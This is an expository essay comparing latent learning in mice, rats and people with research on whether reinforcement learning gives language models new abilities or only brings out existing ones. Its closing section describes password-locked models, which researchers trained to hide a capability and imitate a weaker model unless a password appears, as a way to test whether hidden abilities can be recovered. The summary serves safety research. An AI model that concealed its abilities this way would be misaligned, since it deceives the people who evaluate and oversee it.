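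A fair test would fix the measure in advance and use it to predict when new learners will improve, and it would include some learners that never do. Networks with the same design but different random starting weights often leave a plateau at different times. If the measure taken halfway along the plateau predicts which networks will leave first better than their scores at that point do, hindsight cannot explain the result. Changing the measured quantity should then change the length of the plateau, as it did when Gopalani and Hu altered attention. Nobody has tried the equivalent on the mice, which would be to disturb the piriform cortex during the extra days of training and then test whether the mice do worse on the difficult smells.

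## Whether rewarded behaviour understates what an animal knows

Besides recording from neurons, experimenters can look for hidden progress by changing the test conditions and seeing whether an animal that was doing badly suddenly does well. Tolman's rats improved after he put food in the maze, but the animals in the experiments below improved when experimenters stopped giving the reward.

### Removing the lick tube

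In *Dissociating task acquisition from expression during learning reveals latent knowledge*, Kuchibhotla, Hindmarsh Sten and colleagues (2019) trained 14 thirsty mice to tell two tones apart. Each mouse sat with its head held still in front of a tube. It got water if it licked after one tone, the target, and a timeout instead if it licked after the other, the foil. The tones were three-quarters of an octave apart, a difference mice can easily hear.

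Partway through a day's training, the experimenters removed the tube for 20 to 40 trials but kept playing the tones. A mouse could still stick out its tongue on these probe trials, but it got no reward for doing so.

Between trials 1,500 and 2,000, the mice licked after 96% of the targets and 82% of the foils on rewarded trials, so they seemed to have learned little more than to lick when they heard a sound. On probe trials in the same sessions, they licked after 93% of the targets and only 19% of the foils.

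Psychologists call a lick to the target a hit and a lick to the foil a false alarm. They often combine the two rates in a measure of discrimination called *d-prime*, written d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. An animal that licks equally often to both tones has a d′ of 0, however often it licks. The probe figures of 93% and 19% give a d′ of 1.5 + 0.9, or about 2.4, and the rewarded figures give about 0.8. When Kuchibhotla and colleagues calculated d′ for each mouse separately, it averaged 0.40 just before they removed the tube, 2.46 while it was gone and 0.53 after they put it back. The mice therefore did not learn the difference during the probe trials, or they would have kept doing well afterwards.

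Removing the tube did not help in the first 500 trials. It cut hits from 82% to 36% and false alarms from 78% to 25%, and d′ stayed close to zero. The mice licked less without the tube but had hardly begun to tell the tones apart.

The experimenters tracked both measures in seven mice throughout training. They classed a mouse as expert once its d′ was above 2 and its false-alarm rate was below 50% for at least 100 trials.

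| | Rewarded trials | Probe trials |
|---|---|---|
| Average trials of training to reach expert level | 4,728 | 1,765 |
| Fastest mouse | 2,187 | 1,348 |
| Slowest mouse | 8,838 | 2,332 |

The slowest mouse needed four times as much training as the fastest by the rewarded measure, but less than twice as much by the probe measure. Kuchibhotla and colleagues conclude that the mice learned at similar speeds and differed mainly in how soon they used what they knew. The probe dates are less precise, though. One mouse, for example, had 24 training sessions but only six probe sessions. Testing all the mice at a few similar points could also make them look more alike than they were.

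### Levers, rats and ferrets

A mouse licks both to respond and to drink, so the tube itself might have provoked licking. In a control experiment, mice pressed a lever instead, and the tube appeared only briefly to deliver the water. Until then, rewarded and probe trials looked the same to the mouse. Between trials 1,500 and 2,000, the mice pressed after 95% of targets and 80% of foils on rewarded trials, and after 87% of targets and 38% of foils on probe trials. The difference between rewarded and probe trials was smaller than with licking but still large.

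Six freely moving rats had a different task: a tone alone meant that food was coming, while a light five seconds before the tone meant that it was not. Early in training, the rats spent 61% of the next five seconds at the food cup when food was due and 50% when it was not. On trials where the experimenters withheld food whichever signal they gave, the figures were 70% and 31%. Two ferrets that learned to distinguish trains of clicks also did better on probe trials much earlier in training.

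Kuchibhotla and colleagues also reanalysed a 1984 experiment in which a tone predicted a shock unless a light came first. Rats pressed a lever for sucrose throughout, and the experimenters measured fear by how much the pressing slowed. On trials without shocks, the rats pressed more than before during the tone that followed the light, but not during the tone alone, so they discriminated better between the two. These rats had already completed their training, so the result concerns how well they used what they knew and doesn't show that they had learned it early.

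### Reading out the same knowledge differently

To explain the results, Kuchibhotla and colleagues built a model in which learning happens only on rewarded trials. Each tone both excites and inhibits a decision unit, and the animal is likely to lick if the excitation is stronger. Removing the reward doesn't change the learned strengths, only the *read-out*, the calculation that turns them into a decision.

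Suppose that after some training both tones provide 3 units of excitation, while the target provides 0.5 units of inhibition and the foil provides 4. On a probe trial, the net drive is 2.5 for the target and −1 for the foil, so the mouse licks only to the target. If inhibition counts for half as much on rewarded trials, the net drives there are 2.75 and 1, so the mouse licks to both. With more training, the foil's inhibition passes 6 units and the mouse stops licking to it on rewarded trials too. A single learning process therefore produces an early rise in performance on probe trials and a later one on rewarded trials.

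Simpler changes to the read-out fitted the data less well. The mice licked to more than half the foils on rewarded trials but to fewer than half on probe trials, which could not happen if reward only made choices more random. Raising the threshold for licking fitted better but could not match both learning curves at once.

The model's explanation of individual differences is less convincing. Varying the strength of inhibition alone could reproduce 99.7% of the largest difference between mice, but varying only the learning rates could reproduce 74.8%, and varying only the starting strengths 70.8%. Because these percentages overlap, they don't show how much each setting contributed, and the mice may still have learned at somewhat different speeds.

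Licking to both tones may also be sensible. Suppose a thirsty mouse values a drop of water at 1 and a timeout at −0.1. Licking benefits it on average whenever the chance of water is above about 9%, so it should lick even when it is 85% sure it has heard the foil. Kuchibhotla and colleagues calculated that licking to both tones earned the most water early in training. They also suggest impulsiveness as a cause, because the mice responded faster when water was available.

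Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, point out that mice are thirstiest at the start of a session, when even expert mice lick to more of the foils. They also report that on rewarded trials, mice began to hesitate before licking to the foil well before they stopped licking. Because this early sign of learning doesn't depend on taking the reward away, it supports the idea that rewarded scores lag behind knowledge.

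### Silencing the auditory cortex

Drieu, Zhu and colleagues then looked for this early learning in the brain, using nearly the same task (*Rapid emergence of latent knowledge in the sensory cortex drives learning*, a 2024 preprint that *Nature* published in 2025). In eight mice, they used light to switch on inhibitory neurons that silenced the auditory cortex, which processes sound, on 90% of rewarded trials. They left the cortex working on the other 10% and on all probe trials. Eight control mice received the same light, but their neurons did not respond to it.

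This design separates learning from performance. If silencing the cortex only made it harder to respond correctly at the time, the mice would do as well as the controls on probe trials, when the cortex was working.

| Stage | Effect of silencing |
|---|---|
| Acquisition, while probe scores rise | The mice learned more slowly and did worse even on probe trials |
| Expression, while rewarded scores rise | Accuracy improved on trials with the cortex working but stayed poor on silenced trials |
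| Expert performance | The effect faded; in four mice first silenced at this stage, there was none |

The mice did not need the auditory cortex simply to hear the difference between the tones. On the first day of training, Drieu and colleagues could already tell from its activity which tone had played, and this did not improve with practice. Silencing the visual cortex did not affect performance, so the light used for silencing was not distracting the mice. The auditory cortex seems to have helped the mice link the tones to their consequences, after which other parts of the brain could do the task without it.

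Drieu and colleagues then recorded from the auditory cortex of five mice as they learned. One group of 155 neurons became active late in the trial, after the mouse had licked to the target. These neurons were just as active on probe trials, when no water came, but stayed quiet when the mouse ignored the target or licked spontaneously between blocks of trials. Drieu and colleagues therefore interpret the activity as a prediction of reward. The activity appeared abruptly, within 40 hits, on the first day of training. It grew stronger through the expression stage and faded once the mice were experts.

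According to the OneNeuro Initiative's *Brain imaging reveals surprises about learning* (2025), a statement from Johns Hopkins University, the mice learned the task in 20 to 40 tries. This claim is stronger than the recordings support. The early signal suggests that a mouse expected water after licking to the target, but the mouse also had to learn not to expect water after licking to the foil. Early in training, the same signal often followed these false alarms, so the mice still expected water after them. In the 2019 experiment, mice hardly distinguished the tones on probe trials during the first 500 trials.

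Drieu and colleagues sorted false alarms by whether the reward signal followed. In one mouse, it followed 101 of 423 false alarms on rewarded trials. Across the mice, false alarms with the signal were most common during acquisition and became rare afterwards, although the mice went on licking to the foil. Kishore Kuchibhotla, who led both studies, interprets many of the later errors as experiments by the mice. In the university's statement, he says the team could tell a mistake from a case where the mouse "just wanted to give the other option a shot".

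The recordings support only part of this interpretation. A missing reward signal suggests that the mouse did not expect water, but it could have licked anyway because it was exploring, impulsive or not paying attention. Drieu and colleagues mention all three possibilities. If mice lick to explore, they should lick to the foil more often after a period in which the rule might have changed, which would be worth testing.

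In further experiments, Drieu and colleagues silenced the cortex only after the mouse had licked. Silencing after false alarms reduced accuracy on probe trials over the first six days. Silencing after hits weakened the response to the target but did not reduce accuracy. The mice evidently learned a good deal from unrewarded licks.

### A weaker urge to respond

The strongest objection to these experiments is that d′ can rise when an animal merely becomes less inclined to respond. Kurtenbach, Ort and colleagues tested this with people in *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* (2022). On each trial, participants saw one of 12 unfamiliar objects on a screen and chose whether to press a button. Pressing earned two cents for six of the objects and lost two cents for the other six. Not pressing earned nothing and gave no feedback. Five times during the task, feedback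 stopped for 36 trials, and participants had been told to carry on as before when this happened. The analysis includes the 60 of 85 volunteers who learned the task well enough.

Like the mice, people did better without feedback, with a d′ 0.47 higher than in the preceding 36 trials. Part of this gain was ordinary learning, since the trials without feedback came later. When feedback returned, d′ fell by 0.15. If learning added about the same amount at both changes, removing feedback accounts for roughly 0.31 of the 0.47 gain.

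But the participants also pressed less often for both kinds of object. Hits fell by 8 percentage points and false alarms by 15. To find out why, Kurtenbach and colleagues fitted a model in which each object has a learned value Q, and the probability of pressing is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Q + b)/τ))

Here b is the urge to respond, whatever the object. The lower the *temperature* τ (tau), the more closely choices follow the values. Kurtenbach and colleagues reasoned that removing feedback should lower τ if it uncovered knowledge, and b if it only made people more cautious.

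The model fitted best when b changed and τ stayed the same. When both could change, b again fell clearly, but τ did not differ reliably.

A change in b can raise d′ because the curve in the formula flattens near 0% and 100%. The table shows a learner that values a good object at 0.6 and a bad one at 0.1, with τ fixed at 0.2. Both values are positive because people start out inclined to press and have not yet fully learned which objects lose money.

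| Urge to respond, b | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 99% | 92% | 1.04 |
| 0.2 | 98% | 82% | 1.19 |
| 0 | 95% | 62% | 1.36 |
| −0.2 | 88% | 38% | 1.49 |

From the first row to the last, d′ rises by almost half, although the learner's knowledge of the objects stays the same. The hit rate starts on the flat part of the curve, so it falls by only 11 points, while the false-alarm rate falls by 54.

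Kurtenbach and colleagues suggest that people pressed more when feedback was available because pressing was the only way to learn about an object. Without feedback, they would learn nothing from pressing, so they had less reason to press when unsure. This resembles the idea that the mice were exploring, so the two groups of researchers disagree more about what the improvement reveals than about motives.

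### Comparing the mice with the people

A lower urge to respond explains the people's results better than the mice's. In the formula, lowering b divides the odds of responding by the same factor for both stimuli. The mice's odds of licking to the foil were about 4.4 to 1 on rewarded trials and 0.23 to 1 on probe trials, a 19-fold drop. Their odds of licking to the target were about 23 to 1 on rewarded trials. Dividing those odds by 19 gives 1.2 to 1, or a hit rate of 54%, but the actual hit rate on probe trials was 93%.

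This calculation assumes that 96% was a fair measure of the mice's urge to lick to the target, but they may have missed a few targets only because their attention wandered. If they would otherwise have licked to 99.6% of targets, the same drop in the urge to lick would have left hits at 93%. In that case, though, the odds of licking on rewarded trials were already more than 50 times higher for the target than for the foil. A general drop in the urge to lick can make such a difference easier to see, but it cannot create one. Either way, the mice knew much more about the tones than their rewarded scores suggested.

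The lever experiment gives weaker evidence. The same calculation predicts a hit rate of 75% on probe trials, and the mice reached 87%, with a standard error of about 5 points. A lower urge to respond is harder to reconcile with the food-cup results, because the rats spent less time at the cup when no food was due and, if anything, more when it was. In the fear experiment, the rats responded more, so a lower urge to act cannot explain the improvement, though a general drop in fear might.

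Kurtenbach and colleagues did not test the exact model that Kuchibhotla and colleagues proposed, because none of the four versions they tested allowed the inhibition learned for the bad objects to count for more without feedback. Both effects may therefore occur, with the general urge mattering more in people and inhibition mattering more in mice.

Experimenters could test whether removing the reward only lowers the urge to lick by varying that urge on rewarded trials, for example by giving mice different amounts of water before a session or changing how often the target plays. They could then plot hit rates against false-alarm rates. If lowering the urge is all that removing the reward does, the probe trials should fall on the same curve as the rewarded trials. If mice on probe trials still lick to 93% of targets at a false-alarm rate of 19%, while rewarded mice with that false-alarm rate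 lick to far fewer, removing the reward must do something more.

Another test would have mice lick left after one tone and right after the other. A general urge to lick would not favour either side, so Kurtenbach and colleagues predict no improvement when the reward is removed. An improvement would count strongly against their explanation, but no improvement would be harder to interpret, because weaker inhibition of licking might not affect the choice of side either. They also predict that people would do worse without feedback in a task that favours holding back.

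### When the reward stops for good

Probe trials have to be few because, if the water never comes back, a mouse eventually stops licking to the target too, which psychologists call *extinction*. A test at that point would make it look as though the mouse had learned nothing, but it may have either lost what it learned or stopped acting on it.

In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a cue that no longer predicts anything loses strength the same way it gained it. With a learning rate of 0.3, a strength of 1 falls to 0.03 after ten trials without reward. If that strength were all the animal had learned, the response should stay absent until the reward returned, and relearning should take about as long as the original learning. Three well-established findings contradict these predictions.

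The first is *spontaneous recovery*. Ivan Pavlov, who studied salivation in dogs, found that an extinguished response often came back after a rest, without further training. The recovered response is usually weaker than the original and fades again if the reward is still withheld. But a rest cannot teach a dog that a signal predicts food, so some of the original learning must have survived.

The second is *renewal*, the return of a response when the animal leaves the place where extinction happened. In 1979 Mark Bouton and Robert Bolles taught rats to fear a signal in one box and extinguished the fear in a different box. When they put the rats back in the first box, the fear returned. The rats seem to have learned that the signal was safe in the second box while remembering that it was dangerous in the first.

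The Rescorla–Wagner rule can partly explain renewal if the box counts as a cue. If the signal starts with a strength of 1 and the second box with 0, both lose strength at the same rate without shocks until their total is zero, leaving the signal at 0.5 and the box at −0.5. Back in the first box, the signal still has half its strength. However, in tests, Bouton and his colleagues often found no evidence that the place of extinction had itself become a safety signal. Bouton concluded that the animal instead uses the place to interpret the signal, much as a reader uses the rest of a sentence to interpret an ambiguous word.

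The third finding is fast relearning, or *savings*. An animal that has stopped responding often regains the response in far fewer rewarded trials than it first took to learn it. Savings are weaker evidence than renewal, because the animal may have kept only something general, such as paying attention to the signal or being used to the apparatus. To rule this out, an experimenter has to show that the animal relearns the old signal faster than it learns a new one. Relearning can also be slower than first learning. In some of Bouton's experiments, rats took longer to become afraid again after a long extinction than rats learning for the first time, perhaps because they treated the first new shocks as exceptions.

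Extinction may also erase some memories. It seemed to do so when Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues mixed rewards for another tone into the unrewarded trials. Age seems to matter too. Jee Hyun Kim and Rick Richardson found that rats a little over two weeks old did not regain an extinguished fear when moved to a different place, but rats about a week older did.

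## Whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities

When the water reward was removed, mice showed that they knew more about two tones than their rewarded licking had suggested. Similarly, when reward raises a language model's scores, it is hard to tell whether the model has learned something new or started to use what it already knew. After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model solves many problems that its base model usually gets wrong. The base model may already have produced correct answers to these problems on rare occasions, which reward then made common, a process researchers call *elicitation*. Alternatively, training may build solutions that the base model did not have.

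The way the algorithms work seems to support the first view. They strengthen or weaken answers that the model itself writes, so a correct answer has to turn up before reward can act on it. But game-playing programs also learn from their own attempts. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, started with random moves. Every move in its later games was available to it from the beginning, yet nobody would say that it could already play Go. Which view is right therefore depends largely on how rare an answer can be before we say that a model cannot produce it.

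### What a single attempt misses

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem each time it tries. A test that allows one attempt will nearly always record a failure. But the chance of failing 256 times in a row is 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.6%, so the model has a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. *Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For one problem with a success probability of p per attempt, its expected value is

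pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 8% | 72% | 99% |
| 2% | 2% | 28% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 81% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model has a 40% chance per attempt of solving each problem in one half of a test and a 2% chance in the other half. Training raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to 0.1%. The average score then rises from 21% to 45% with one attempt per problem, but falls from nearly 100% to 61% with 256 attempts. The base model scores higher than the trained model once each problem gets five or more attempts.

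### Base models that catch up

Real models often show this pattern. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with copies trained by reward on mathematics. The trained copies did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problems, the largest base model, with 32 billion weights, was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The researchers found much the same in models that write code and models that answer questions about images, although these had usually been trained beyond the base stage before reinforcement learning began.

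They also followed a single run, in which the share of training problems that the model solved on one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% as training continued, while the share it solved within 256 attempts kept falling. In another comparison, training increased the number of problems that the model nearly always solved, but also the number that it never solved. On AIME 2024, the trained model solved almost no problems that the base model could not.

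To find out whether the trained model's reasoning was new, Yue and colleagues used *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = e^(−average log-probability of the tokens)

Perplexity is 1 if a model gave every token in an answer a probability of 1, and 2 if the geometric average of the probabilities was ½. The trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, at the lower end of the range for the base model's own answers. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model could already produce this reasoning.

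This is weaker evidence than the pass@k curves. It comes from two problems, with 16 answers from each model to each problem, and an average over tokens can hide a decisive step that the base model would rarely take. If the base model gives one such step in a 1,000-token answer a probability of one in 10,000, that step raises the perplexity by less than 1%. The answer's perplexity would look ordinary even though the base model would almost never write that answer.

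A simpler explanation for the base models' advantage over many attempts is that training makes answers less varied. Yue and colleagues tested this by making the trained model's choices more random until its outputs had the same entropy as the base model's. The trained model then did slightly better over many attempts but still worse than the base model, so lost variety explains only part of the gap.

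The narrowing isn't inevitable. On the MATH problems, the model that Zhu and colleagues trained only on penalties did as well as its base model over 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues established that the ordinary training runs of early 2025 mostly made models more reliable on problems they could already solve. Those runs still left the models far from fully reliable on such problems. With each of six algorithms, the trained model's score on one attempt remained more than 40 points below the base model's score on 256.

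### Did reward produce the "aha moment"?

The best-known example on the other side is DeepSeek's R1. During training, the model began to write passages in which it stopped, questioned a step and started again. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats the usual interpretation of this "aha moment", which is that reward training led the model to develop self-reflection spontaneously.

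But Zichen Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model behind R1, already wrote such passages. Yue and colleagues sampled a base model 2,048 times on the hardest AIME 2024 problems and also found them in some of the correct answers they read. Those answers tended to be long, and the model went back over its own steps.

The model therefore showed this behaviour before reinforcement learning, but the training may still have taught it when to use it. A base model that sometimes writes "wait, let me check" may do so as often after a correct step as after a wrong one. Learning to check mainly after mistakes would be useful, and a few reflective passages among thousands of attempts cannot show whether the base model could already do that.

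### Random and wrong rewards

If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a model already has, the rewards may not need to be accurate. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 points when the rewards were correct. Rewarding wrong answers also raised the score. The effect depended heavily on the model, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the gains were weaker for OLMo2 and Llama3.

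Random rewards strengthen good and bad answers as often as they weaken them, so their effects should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues suggested that GRPO's limit on step size prevents this. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to about 0.024 in one round. A token at 0.9 would reach its limit at 1.08, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the limit never restricts its rise. Both tokens are limited in how far they can fall. Common tokens therefore gain more than they lose, and the model does more of what it usually does. For Qwen2.5-Math, that included working through problems in computer code, which tended to give right answers.

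*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives a different explanation, in which clipping mainly changes how varied the answers are. On this account, random rewards help strong models because those models write fewer wrong answers that could get a reward by chance.

Others suspect that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes most of the gains from false rewards to memorised problems from MATH-500. On new problems that the models could not have seen, only correct rewards brought consistent improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that training with false rewards substantially raised Qwen3-8B's scores on six sets of problems but barely changed those of Llama and OLMo models. It also reports a direct test of memory, in which models were given the beginning of a problem and had to complete it. Training with false rewards made Qwen2.5-Math-7B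 better at this, improved Qwen3-8B less, and hardly changed the Llama and OLMo models.

Memorised answers are a kind of latent knowledge, but not the kind that matters to people asking whether a model can reason. Memory also can't be the whole explanation. Mao and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and gave them to saved copies of OLMo-2 from different stages of training.

- Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards did much, with average gains of about half a percentage point.
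- At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised the score by 79.5 points on average from a start of 2.5%, while random rewards added only 4.3.
- Shortly after the model began a further stage of training on selected, task-focused text, random rewards added 26.8 points on average to a score of 13.5%.

The last result is fragile. Four of the eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5%, and they account for the average. Of twelve copies saved during this later stage, only three gained more than 10 points on average from random rewards, and one lost 11.8 points.

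In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two of these copies, an older one from just before the later stage and a newer one from just after it began, on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the older copy had written the answers, the newer copy gained 4.5 points on average and the older copy gained 0.6. When the newer copy had written them, the newer copy gained 13.7 points and the older copy gained 2.9. Both copies trained on the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance, so the account in *Exploration vs Exploitation* cannot explain the difference between them.

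They then replaced the questions with strings of random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When the instruction was random too, no run got above 23%. The questions contained no mathematics and the rewards gave no information about which answers were right, so the model must already have had most of the ability behind the 48-point gain.

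But that figure comes from the best run, and identifying it requires knowing the right answers. Mao and colleagues proved that random rewards carry no information about correctness during training, but the proof doesn't cover selecting the best run afterwards. They also acknowledge that the model may only have learned to produce its answers more reliably, without any deeper change.

The results with random rewards are therefore good evidence that some gains are elicitation, but they do not show that correct rewards work the same way. The copy from the end of pretraining gained about eighteen times as much from correct rewards as from random ones, so it evidently used the information in the correct rewards.

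### Is training on one's own answers latent learning?

Xiong and colleagues based an experiment on the comparison with Tolman's rats. In an "unrewarded exploration" phase, they had models answer questions and trained them on every answer, right or wrong, as if each had an advantage of 1. In a second phase, they switched to ordinary GRPO with correct rewards. The table gives average scores over six sets of mathematics problems.

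| Model | Before training | Unrewarded phase only | Rewards only | Unrewarded phase, then rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

Llama-3.1-8B's score more than doubled without reward, but its starting score was suspiciously low. The model solved only 23% of the GSM8K problems, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B solved 45.6%. Meta, which made both models, had reported about 84% for the larger one. The model probably lost many points because of how it wrote its answers. Training on its own output raised its GSM8K score to 64.4%, still below Meta's figure.

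The Qwen models gained only 2 to 3 points from the unrewarded phase. Having that phase first also gave only a small advantage, of 0.4 to 3.1 points. These figures use the best average from each run, and two of the six tests have very few problems. Llama-3.1-8B's gain of 6.7 points on AIME 2024 and its loss of 5 points on AMC 2023, another competition, each amount to two problems.

The unrewarded phase may help because it in effect rewards short answers, which could improve a model that rambles. If every answer gets the same advantage, the average policy gradient update is normally zero, for the same reason that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged. But the formula that Xiong and colleagues use also divides each answer's contribution by its length. On the first update, this is mathematically the same as giving every answer a reward of 1/length, so an answer of 200 tokens gets a reward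 of 0.005 and one of 1,000 tokens gets 0.001.

Their own explanation is a proof that performance cannot fall below the reference model's, provided that the model generating the answers already tends to choose better tokens than the reference does. The two models are identical at the start, so the formula initially leaves the policy unchanged, and the proof does not explain how the improvement begins.

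Tolman's latent learning differed from this in two ways. His rats went through a maze they had never seen and could learn from each run where a turn led, while a model that trains on its own answers gets no outside information except what kind of question to expect. The rats also improved little until they found food, and then improved suddenly. The models improved during the unrewarded phase, and after reward they ended up about where reward alone would have taken them. A closer test of Tolman's idea would compare how quickly models with and without the unrewarded phase improve once the rewards begin.

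Thorndike's law of exercise, which holds that repetition alone strengthens a connection, describes this training better. Pretraining is the closest match to Blodgett's unrewarded runs, since the model takes in a great deal of new information with no task reward. Reinforcement learning then supplies the reward, as food did in Blodgett's experiment.

### Longer training and combined skills

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued in 2025 that most training runs were too short to produce new abilities. In ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), they trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and following written instructions. The training penalized the model for drifting from a reference copy, so they periodically replaced that copy with a recent version of the model to keep the penalty from holding back learning.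 The trained model reliably solved some kinds of puzzle that the starting model almost never solved, however many attempts it had. On several mathematics tests, though, the chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts stayed flat or fell, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

ProRL suggests that whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities depends on the task. A model trained on a great deal of mathematics has little left to learn about school competition problems, but its training data may include very few examples of an unusual puzzle. The starting model had learned to reason from R1's outputs before ProRL began, so the experiment does not show what long training would do for a base model.

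Other researchers tested whether a model can gain new abilities by combining old ones. Lifan Yuan and colleagues invented functions that rearrange text, gave them meaningless names and taught a model what each did. They then hid the definitions and rewarded the model for working out the result of applying one function to the output of another. The model could then handle longer chains than any in its training. Rewarding it for single functions did not have this effect, and neither did training it to imitate correct answers to the combined problems.

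Wang, Li and colleagues (*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, 2026) got a different result when they rewarded models only for single steps. They used four invented systems of symbols, so that models could not have memorised the answers. In one, each symbol is three letters, and two symbols are combined by adding their letters position by position, with A as 0 and Z as 25, and wrapping back to A after Z. For example, A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The other systems were coded steps forwards and backwards, strings of knitting instructions that can cancel each other out, and the moves of a Rubik's cube.

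Wang and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models for 100 steps of GRPO on problems with one operation, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that a starting model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became solvable, which they defined as a success rate of at least 12.5%. The average success rate on these newly solvable problems rose from 0 to 60%.

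Their explanation is that the success rates of the steps multiply, as in Huang and colleagues' lists of instructions. If training raises the success rate per step from 30% to 70%, the chance of solving a five-step problem rises from 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, to 0.7⁵, or 17%. Improving each step by a factor of about 2.3 therefore makes solving the whole problem about 70 times as likely. As expected, the models' success on whole problems closely followed the product of their success rates on the steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

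The two composition experiments may disagree because their models started with different skills. If a model can already use the result of one step in the next, it only needs to make each step more reliable. Otherwise it has to learn to link the steps, which it can't practice on single-step problems. Epstein's pigeons similarly combined two separately trained acts into a solution that nobody had rewarded.

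Training also caused the Llama and Gemma models to lose some single-step skills that they had mastered, while Qwen lost few. Wang and colleagues explain that the algorithm raises the average reward, so a large gain on common problems can outweigh a loss on rare ones. The same process would produce the crossing curves that Yue and colleagues found.

### Very rare or absent

Wang and colleagues count an ability as absent if the model fails in all of 128 attempts. But a model that fails 128 times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 2.3% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts, so Yue and colleagues would count the same problem as one that the base model can solve.

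In the five-step example, a model with a success rate of 0.24% has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row but a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. The two groups would agree on what happened, but one would call the later success a new ability and the other would call it elicitation.

More attempts will not settle the question, because a softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a base model can in principle write every possible answer. Testers often exclude the rarest tokens, however. Yue and colleagues used a common setting that drops the least likely tokens at each step, up to about 5% of the total probability. A solution that needs one of the dropped tokens would never appear, no matter how many attempts the model made.

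A more informative measure would be how many attempts the base model needs to match one attempt by the trained model. In the five-step example it needs about 70, which someone could feasibly run. If a problem has 20 steps and training raises the success rate per step from 30% to 90%, the chance of solving it rises from about one in 29 billion to 12%, and the base model needs about 3.5 billion attempts to match one. Nobody could run that many, even though the base model could already do each step some of the time. "Mere elicitation" seems to me the wrong description of what the trained model can do, even if it is a fair description of each step.

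Lucky guesses also inflate pass@k. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right answer within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of six, and the trained model for four of six. These results suggest that guessing does not explain their main result, though six problems is a very small sample. Code is a better test because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of checks by luck.

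Much of the evidence comes from Qwen models, which improve when trained with rewards that hardly help other model families. A result that holds only for Qwen may reflect its pretraining data more than the effects of reinforcement learning.

### What the strongest models can show

The leading commercial models of 2026 solve far harder mathematics than any model in these experiments. If such a model proves something nobody had proved before, it cannot have memorised the proof. The result also shows that the whole process, from pretraining to the final search for an answer, can produce new mathematics.

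When developers keep a model's training recipe secret, a published result does not show which part of the process was responsible. Outsiders do not know how much worked mathematics the model was trained on, whether it was also trained on another model's solutions, how long the reinforcement learning lasted or how many attempts came before the published one. To credit reinforcement learning, they would need to test the model from just before that stage, with the same tools and the same number of attempts. They also cannot assume that a limit found in models with 7 or 32 billion weights and short training runs applies to these systems.

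### Models with an ability hidden on purpose

Nobody knows for certain what an ordinary model could do before training. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding an ability themselves. They trained models to answer well when the question contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the ability by training the models further without the password.

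On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations on one kind of problem also improved answers to other kinds. Reinforcement learning, which used only scores, often worked too, but it was less dependable when the model's visible answers were very poor, which is another instance of the cold-start problem.

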